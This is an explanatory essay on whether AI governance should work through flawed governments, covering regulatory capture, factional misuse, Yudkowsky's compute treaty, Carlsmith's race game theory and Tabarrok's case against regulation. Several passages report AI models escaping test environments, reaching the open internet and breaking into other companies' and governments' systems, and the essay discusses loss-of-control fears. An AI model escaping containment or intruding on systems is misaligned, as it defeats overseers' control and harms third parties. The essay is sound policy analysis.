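# Governing AI through flawed governments: capture, factional misuse and the case for state action

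## What the question is, and what capture means

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports on those tests while the government implemented a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the main points.

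AI governance means the rules, tests and institutions by which people steer how others build and use AI. Most proposals for it rely on governments for at least part of the work, and governments are flawed. They give in to the companies they regulate, or to whoever won the last election, and sometimes they do the job badly. The question is whether the governance of advanced AI should rely on governments despite these flaws.

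People give roughly three answers. Some want the state to govern AI despite its flaws, because they think only a government is strong enough to stop a reckless developer, and they see the flaws as a reason to repair it. Others want to keep governments out of AI governance as much as possible and rely on the companies, private auditors, insurers, and ordinary contract and tort law. A third group would give the state real powers but limit them from the start, so that a bad government that later takes office has less power to abuse.

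### What a state can do for AI safety

The most distinctive thing a state can do is compel. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" shaped most later work on capture, argued that the state has one basic resource that even its most powerful citizens lack, "the power to coerce" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Laws, penalties and inspections all rely on this power. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend exports of its two newest models and to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled access to both (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). No private body could have forced Anthropic to do this. An insurer can refuse cover and an auditor can withhold a certificate, but a developer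 willing to go without them can carry on. Even private contracts ultimately depend on courts to enforce them.

Of the state's functions, funding safety research is the one private bodies can most nearly take over, because philanthropists and AI companies can also pay for it. The state's advantage is that it can spend more and wait longer for results. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that public funding and government purchasing often shape a technology long before anyone can sell it at a profit.

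A state can also gather information, as it does for car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Nothing as firm exists for AI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as deeper oversight. But CAISI tests by agreement with the developers, and private evaluators already do much the same work, also by agreement. Leading AI companies regularly bring in outside groups to measure their models' capabilities and look for weaknesses, according to a letter in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Private groups lack classified intelligence and any prospect of a law that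 obliges companies to give them access.

Finally, a state can coordinate among firms and with other countries. Firms can agree on shared testing methods without a government, but they cannot sign a treaty or promise that a rival will keep to one. Governments already do a modest amount of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI, which NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, has publicised. But coordination need not mean stricter rules. The Department of Commerce lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISI's official duties.

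### What regulatory capture is

People use "capture" for almost any policy that a company likes, so the term needs a careful definition. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it, because a few firms with a lot at stake push harder than a public with little reason to pay attention. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, but people have associated it with him ever since.

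Later economists examined how the influence works. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of several channels, including revolving doors (officials moving to and from jobs in the industry), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure. What counts as capture also depends on how broadly regulation is defined. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* adopts Dal Bó's broad view that economic regulation covers every form of state intervention in the economy. On that view, a tax break for data centres that companies won by lobbying could count as capture, even though it isn't regulation in the everyday sense.

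For weighing evidence, the most useful definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They mean by regulatory capture that regulation, whether in the statute or in the way an agency applies it, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

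1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring the shift about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An old example shows why Carpenter and Moss set this demanding standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision but supervised almost nothing, and that with age it would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the industry had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it is only one interested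 observer's prediction. Finding that an industry gained from a rule is not enough either. Every policy moves money around, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent will miss some real cases. The difficult one for AI is what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb the industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they can hardly picture another approach. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this counts as capture only if firms set out to produce it. Suppose nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked at one of a few companies, and officials recruited from there sincerely share their old colleagues' outlook. Policy might drift just as far from the public interest without anyone planning it. That would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't be capture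 under that definition. The strict definition is still better to work with, because under the loose one any agreement between a regulator and a company could be called capture.

The other weak point is how to define the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works well for drugs or clean air but less well for frontier AI, where US federal policy has so far consisted largely of executive orders and voluntary agreements. Critics therefore usually have to supply and defend their own account of the public interest.

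Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Capture is strong when the public would do better with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, whatever the regulator's motives, so even a rule written entirely to please an industry is only weakly captured if it does the public some net good. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and their concluding chapter calls capture "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". If they are right, proof that AI companies influence their regulator is not enough to show whether the world would be better without one. We would also need to know how much good the regulator still does.

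Capture does not always produce more rules. Stigler and his contemporaries worried about regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Abolishing the regulator is a poor remedy for corrosive capture, because it gives firms the weaker regulation they wanted.

### Failures that are not capture

Groups other than industries also use governments for their own ends. James Madison, in the tenth of the *Federalist* papers, described a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the "permanent and aggregate interests of the community". For AI policy, it is more useful to define a faction narrowly, as an organised group in or around a government that uses public power for its own benefit. Factional misuse occurs when those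 in office use that power to reward allies, punish opponents or enrich themselves.

The pressure here runs the opposite way from capture. A captured regulator does what companies want, whereas a ruling faction makes companies do what it wants, or makes an example of one. In an August 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained that CAISI's new head had lost the post after four days in April. Many people, he wrote, put this down to the administration's hostility towards the man's former employer, Anthropic. That is an allegation about motive, and a letter from the opposing party doesn't prove it. If true, it would be factional misuse, and to call it capture would send people looking for a lobbyist who may not exist. (Capture is also a poor fit for the pause in CAISI's reports, on the public evidence. OpenAI, one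 of the companies whose models the office tests, had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.)

Bribery is narrower than either. An official takes money or favours in return for a decision, which is usually a crime. Bribery can be a means of capture, but a firm that bribes one inspector once has not steered regulation "consistently or repeatedly", and most of what scholars describe as capture is legal. Carvão and colleagues mention gaps in expertise, revolving doors and the power to set the agenda. Prosecutors can deal with bribes, but they can do little about an honest official who relies on a company's engineers because nobody in the official's own office can check their work.

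That official's trouble may be incompetence, the failure people most often mistake for something more sinister. Incompetence usually comes from a lack of state capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, information and enforcement. CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had no permanent leader as of November. Such an office could miss a dangerous model even if no company or politician wanted it to.

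These failures reinforce one another. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a sceptic of new technology laws, cites the argument that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and so turn to experts in the regulated industry for guidance. Low capacity can therefore lead to capture. The failures still need to be distinguished because their remedies differ and can conflict. More money and better staff help an incompetent agency do its job, but they also help a vindictive faction in control of an agency punish its opponents.

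### A government is made of unequal parts

So far "the government" has sounded like a single actor, which is how Stigler treated it. Carrigan and Coglianese criticize him for making little effort in his 1971 article to distinguish legislators from agency officials, who face different incentives. A state also has courts, regional governments and security services, and some of these may be working well while others are not.

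The US government in the summer of 2026 is an example. The executive order of 2 June told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. By the end of the month Budd, a Republican, was asking the president's advisers to let CAISI publish again, while praising the NSA's expertise. The cabinet was divided too. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), a source said people saw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" beside Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who openly disdained Anthropic. In July CAISI did publish one assessment, of the Chinese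 model Kimi K3, jointly with the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Even people who want governments to do less usually trust one part of the state more than the others. Dickinson distrusts legislatures and agencies on new technology, and expects interest groups to capture them. He prefers the common law, the general rules on fraud, injury and contract that judges develop case by case. But courts are also part of government, and they enforce those rules by compulsion.

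A weak part of a government can also undermine a stronger one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The rulings removed some of the protection that borrowers had in states with careful legislatures. Carpenter and Moss list this among the plausible cases of corrosive capture. So it matters which part of a government holds a power over AI and which other parts can overrule it.

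### The two outcomes people fear

Two fears about AI itself lie behind the argument about institutions. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. There are small-scale hints of how control can slip. Khanna's letter, for example, cites a report that Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. People could still deal with that incident, but the fear is about systems too capable for people to stop.

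The other fear is concentration of power, in which AI helps a few people, a company or a government gain decisive power over everyone else. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, warns that frontier AI firms could gain great influence over politics and regulation. It adds that professions and industries threatened by AI, such as lawyers and media companies, would have their own reasons to pressure such a regulator.

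People who mainly fear losing control of AI tend to want someone with the authority to halt a dangerous project, and a state is the obvious candidate. People who mainly fear concentrated power see that authority as part of the danger, but they too may want a state to have it if a company grows so strong that only a state can restrain it.

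## The case for working through flawed governments

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants states to have that authority, though he doesn't think especially well of them. He grew up reading libertarian writers and still holds that all government rests on violence. He helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that only a law in force everywhere can keep people from building one. He is close to certain that building it soon would kill everyone, but his argument for a law requires only that the risk be too large to leave to the companies' judgement.

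### Why law, and why everywhere

Much of the essay explains why smaller measures fail. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the company down, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all their AI research, the researchers would move to rivals. If a government ruined one developer, others would buy its share of the chips, since Nvidia, the dominant supplier, already sells everything it can make. A local ban on data centres may keep a town's electricity cheap, but a superintelligence trained in Iceland would endanger the town just as much.

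Yudkowsky thinks partial success helps less with AI than with carbon emissions. Each coal plant that campaigners block leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but he thinks closing 5% of AI research would only postpone the same outcome a little, not save 5% of the lives at stake. He therefore thinks the right level of regulation depends on whom a product endangers. If it endangers only willing customers, he would mostly leave it to them and the seller. If it endangers bystanders, cities and countries can try out different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it calls for a treaty.

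A treaty like that needs force behind it, as Yudkowsky openly says. In his view, lawful force differs from other force because people can predict and avoid it. Even when a tax is unfair, people know that paying it keeps the police away. Lawful force also comes from only a few sources, such as a city or a country, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. He was writing after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that such violence is useless as well as wrong, since AI development would continue without Altman.

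He is describing a well-run state and grants that not every country is one. A commenter on the essay objected that governments that routinely make executive exceptions to their own rules also use force capriciously. This is a real gap in an argument for relying on flawed governments. The argument is much stronger for general rules published in advance than for letting officials decide case by case which developer to stop.

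The treaty Yudkowsky wants would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres, where developers could use them only under international supervision. Inspectors could count the chips because frontier training takes thousands of expensive ones from a few manufacturers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at Yudkowsky's institute, sets out a detailed version. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The training limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that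 took about four times as much computation. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, opens some paths to authoritarian rule, and could leak secrets through inspections. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

Yudkowsky's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still cooperated on it, and nuclear weapons spread more slowly than pessimists had forecast, without a world dictatorship. The comparison is imperfect because the two superpowers kept their own bombs while discouraging everyone else's, whereas this treaty would require the two leading AI powers to stop themselves first. As a last resort, Yudkowsky would have the signatories destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even one in nuclear-armed North Korea. He wants them to announce this beforehand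 so that no government misjudges them.

### How legislatures come to act

None of this explains why a legislature would pass such a law. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will kill everyone, but he takes Yudkowsky's goal as given and asks how such a law would get through Congress.

Kuperman argues that public support isn't enough to make Congress act. Majorities of Americans have backed legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still forbids it. A plurality has wanted to end the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the embargo, which dates from 1960, remains. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, yet Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it only in 2016, and the agency didn't ban chrysotile, a form that clearly causes cancer, until 2024. Kuperman says Congress can't be relied on to act unless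 an issue threatens its members' re-election. On AI, it also faces a lobby that has pledged billions of dollars to election races. He wants to elect different politicians and is promoting a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One commenter replied that a tiny chance of electing an ally may be worth less than a modest chance of persuading whoever wins.

Three hand-picked cases of delay can't show how often Congress delays, and it seems to respond to shocks as well as to elections. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'*, from August 2026, quoted Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political fund for AI safety. Carson said that "nobody" in Congress had treated AI regulation as an immediate priority six months earlier, but that a growing number of members now thought AI safety was urgent. In between, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into real-world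 systems. Carson predicted major legislation within eight months, though his job gives him reasons to sound hopeful.

Advocates can also work with the politicians they have. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends measures that serve a government's other aims, such as preparing for cyberattacks, and having draft laws ready for when interest returns. This is less ambitious than seeking a new president, and it suits a government that cares about AI safety only now and then. But if Kuperman is right about what moves Congress, the pressure that could produce a good AI law is the same kind that industries and factions apply, often with more money than advocates have.

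### A race that both sides could decline

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a plainer reason for involving the state. A developer that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead allows, and one that drops out leaves the danger to the developers that remain. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but none can bring that about alone. Carlsmith points out that a basic function of the state is to solve problems like this, where private actors won't coordinate by default.

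Carlsmith would require AI developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their next step is safe. It would have to be at least as detailed as the safety cases for nuclear power or commercial flight, and developers could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified it. That body wouldn't build or control any AI, much as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them. Carlsmith knows that regulatory capture could compromise such a body. He is hopeful about national regulation mainly by comparison with international regulation, because there is no government above national governments.

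Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that the race between the United States and China needn't be a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose you govern one of two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the value of the surviving world is somewhere between that of a world your country leads and that of one the rival leads.

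If a rival rushes, rushing is your better choice too, because getting there first cuts the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% and leaves you with the order you prefer. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which you would accept only if you valued leadership very highly.

How badly? Carlsmith leaves the value of the surviving worlds open, but putting numbers on them makes the condition exact. Count extinction as 0, a world your country leads as 1, a world the rival leads as 0.2 and a shared one as 0.6. If each country has an even chance of winning when both rush, the expected values for you are:

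| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.08 = 0.29 |

Your best reply is to do whatever your rival does, whether that is holding back or rushing. If the same is true for the rival, there are two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. But if the value of the shared world falls to 0.5, mutual restraint is worth only 0.45, less than the 0.50 you could get by rushing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The tipping point is a value of 5/9, or about 0.56. With these risks, which game the two governments are playing depends on how much each minds sharing the future with its rival.

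An enforcer has a different job in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to remove the gain from rushing, through sanctions or something harsher. Inspection alone won't work, because a country would still rush even if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back. In a stag hunt, each country already wants to hold back if the other does, but it needs assurance that the other will. On the numbers in the table, restraint is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is at least 84% likely to show restraint too. Inspectors can help provide that confidence. Governments can also destroy it by what they say, and Carlsmith warns that a country that treats its rival's defection as certain may bring it about.

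Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the same premise as the usual case for racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that powerful could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Informed states should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify a deal because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their models to the public.

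Formal modelling gives a more mixed picture. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It varies how far one state leads, how much winning matters, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses without any agreement. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, as in the stag hunt. But states that are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe will both race. Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as more people take the danger seriously.

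Neither of Carlsmith's games covers a government that doesn't believe in the danger. Such a government will rush whatever anyone else does and won't want a deal, so inspectors can't help. Someone has to convince it of the danger or force it to slow down.

### Why a risky remedy can still be worth it

All of this assumes that governments would do the job tolerably well, which sceptics doubt. Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) argues that governments would make the worst risks worse. In the comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, agreed that regulation often goes wrong but wrote that people should try it anyway, because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) When the researcher Richard Ngo objected to using despair to justify drastic remedies,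 Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it.

By his own account, he had called regulatory capture the most likely outcome, and this had made him seriously question whether his work was helping.

The comparison holds only if the patient is seriously ill and the operation improves the odds. Matthew Barnett, in the same discussion, put the overall chance of AI catastrophe at not much above 10%. On that estimate, hardly any policy could improve the odds by ten percentage points. Delay also does harm, because about 0.7% of people die each year and advanced AI might have saved some of them. Kokotajlo accepted that, for someone who mostly cares about people alive today, a year's delay must reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. He guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve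 the odds by at least ten points, but called the estimate unstable. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation and favours at least a few years of delay, assuming governments could start and end it sensibly. Much of this disagreement about government therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

Kokotajlo also had doubts about the policies then in favour, which combined tests of a model with measures against any dangers the tests found. He feared that these would end in a "selective pause" that spared the big corporations, the ones that most needed to stop. A plain pause appealed to him because companies would find it harder to capture than a more nuanced policy. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a clear standard to measure policy against, suggests why. An exemption for one company is hard to hide when the rule is that nobody may train a larger model. But if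 the rule requires adequate safeguards, the industry's experts will help decide what "adequate" means, and outsiders may never notice the standard slipping.

Kokotajlo's minimum was a duty to report. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish what goals and limits their AIs are supposed to have and why they think the training worked, so that everyone could see if those reasons were weak. A company might lobby until the duty became a formality, but that would do little to keep out competitors, unlike a captured licensing scheme. At the other extreme, he imagined a single United Nations project for all AGI research, with a diverse group of countries voting on each major training run.

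But a pause can't stay perfectly simple. As algorithms improve, the same amount of training yields a more capable model, so somebody has to keep revising a limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and companies will lobby whoever does. In 2024, Kokotajlo didn't expect a pause to happen because he thought the corporations were too powerful. He considered some of the more complicated proposals better and more feasible, though easier to corrupt.

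### What the companies' own staff asked for

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to slow down in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. A copy of the signatures saved on the day of publication lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

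The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Carlsmith. Gold calls them top staffers, but the list also includes a recruiter and an account executive. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi cites a rough count that puts the signatories at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm, and near 10% at Anthropic. He also notes that Elon Musk's xAI is absent.

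The signatories ask that "the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They address only the American government and don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason is that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, the same coordination problem Carlsmith describes. According to the experts in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, thought the statement too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

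Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The statement was therefore not a staff rebellion. Leading companies could profit from a government-set pace that held back their challengers, so the statement is weak evidence about which policy would serve the public. It is better evidence that people at rival companies, some of them very senior, don't think the companies can solve this by themselves.

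Employees were asking a government to act, but some legislators have since asked the companies to do so. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The situation roughly resembles a stag hunt in which nobody wants to go first.

### Developers in other countries

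US law doesn't bind developers in China, and many members of Congress consider that reason enough not to restrict AI at home. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt new AI data centres in the United States until national safeguards are in place. Senator John Fetterman refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", and PBS reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Ocasio-Cortez still introduced the House version in June.

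The bill partly addresses AI development abroad by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office. Yudkowsky recalls raising the problem of foreign development with the people behind a national data-centre ban, who later added a similar provision. The export ban would slow developers who depend on American hardware, but it would do less about chips that are already abroad or that other countries make for themselves.

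National law alone therefore works only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years. Better algorithms shrink any lead. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years.

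Fetterman's objection is a strong argument against stopping at national law, but a weaker one for leaving governments out, because governments hold the tools that reach across borders, such as export controls, sanctions and treaties. Fetterman also assumes that China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The plan is Alibaba's and not the Chinese government's, but an American official could reasonably worry about it.

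Even two willing governments would have trouble deciding when to let development continue. Inside one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. The United States and China have no obvious neutral examiner, and each would expect the other's people on a joint body to pass on whatever they read. A complete halt avoids this problem, but Carlsmith thinks countries are less likely to accept a halt with no way out. He also worries that an international enforcer could gather too much power. He guesses that a large coalition could use its control of chips to hold off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that a pause of several decades might be impossible to enforce.

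## The case for keeping AI governance away from governments

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, agrees with much of the case for worrying about AI, including that people could misuse it, that the systems could act against human interests on their own, and that competition may push companies to move too fast. But he doesn't think it follows that governments should have more control. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that advocates of regulation need a reason to believe that governments would reliably improve the companies' incentives, and that governments' own incentives make such a reason hard to find.

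### What officials get rewarded for

Tabarrok describes a government as thousands of people who each look after their own welfare under loose constraints. They succeed by delivering results before the next election, keeping ahead of rival states and helping small, well-organised groups. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country and after today's officials have left office, so he expects officials to neglect it. He says they already neglect public debt and climate change, since they spend billions subsidising fossil fuels and ignore remedies such as a carbon tax.

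He worries most about military competition. A government could regulate AI companies strictly and still race to put AI into weapons, policing and propaganda. He thinks states did the same with nuclear technology, holding back civilian power while building the most dangerous weapons in history. Yudkowsky treats the same history as a precedent for his treaty because he focuses on how slowly the bomb spread to other countries.

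David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a government can do more of one thing without doing more of another. A state can restrain OpenAI whether or not it also builds AI weapons, so fear of the weapons is no reason to oppose the restraint. He also argued that as long as companies do the basic research, slowing them down slows military AI too. That seems right, unless the government responds by building its own laboratory.

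Organised groups are the other problem with government control of AI. According to a summary that Tabarrok quotes, at a Senate hearing in May 2023 Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news and Marsha Blackburn about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

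Even advocates who get the law they want may come to regret it. Tabarrok's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study environmental effects before they approve a project. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. As a result, one of the environmental movement's great victories now hinders clean energy. He expects AI safety advocates to do no better, especially since many of them want a permit system for AI models.

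One bad law doesn't show that AI laws would usually turn out badly. The commenter tlevin answered Tabarrok by citing the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging CFCs, but neither of them tried to count how often such laws succeed. Another commenter pointed out that the people who pushed Germany to invest in solar research in the early 2000s did a lot of good without having to defend the rest of German energy policy. Tabarrok called this fair, but still thought that advocates spread a fear of AI that others can use to justify bad policies. His remaining argument is a warning about how to campaign, which is much weaker than the claim in his title.

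He also wrote in 2024 that no government would consider regulating AI systems that might act against their makers' intentions. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at UK AISI, replied that the institute was already studying that threat. By 2026 three American states had AI safety laws.

### The retiring farmer

A reader called cousin_it asked Tabarrok why someone who thinks officials are short-sighted would trust companies that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered with the example of a farmer about to retire, who looks after the soil even though someone else will farm it next, because a buyer would pay less for a ruined field. The price of an asset depends on what people expect it to earn for years to come, so even a departing owner has a reason to care about the future, while a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell.

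This is a good argument about soil. It works much less well for extinction.

A company's share price can partly reflect the risk of extinction, because a company that may not exist in ten years is worth less today. But the price includes only the shareholders' lost profits, not the loss of everyone else's lives. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a risky project would raise that to $1.5 trillion if it works but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The company's expected value with the project is 0.9 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.35 trillion. Shareholders who looked only at the price would go ahead at any risk of extinction below one in three.

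The market may misprice even the risk that shareholders themselves bear. When investors underestimate an ordinary danger, someone who sees it coming can profit by betting against the company, just as the farmer's buyer gains from checking the soil because they expect to farm it next year. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so traders have little reason to correct the price for that risk.

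Shareholders and executives don't want to die either, which must restrain them somewhat. But that restraint has nothing to do with asset prices, and officials have the same reason to be careful. As Seth Herd wrote in the same discussion, at least some of them care about their children and grandchildren. The farmer example therefore gives us little reason to prefer companies to governments when it comes to extinction.

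Prices also leave out smaller harms to outsiders. If the farmer's fertiliser poisons a neighbour's well, the farm may sell for just as much. AI companies harmed outsiders in a similar way in the summer of 2026, when their badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the companies had not yet released the models involved. The victims couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere, because they weren't customers.

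They can sue, and if companies expect to pay for such harm, the cost will show up in the share price after all. But that relies on courts, which are part of government, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, conclude that the most serious risks from advanced AI are "precisely the kinds of externalities that markets handle poorly". (An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction.)

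Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways. He may still be right about harms that eventually reach the owners, such as a reputation for unreliable products, because share prices may well reflect more distant consequences than elections do.

### How regulation could cause the catastrophe

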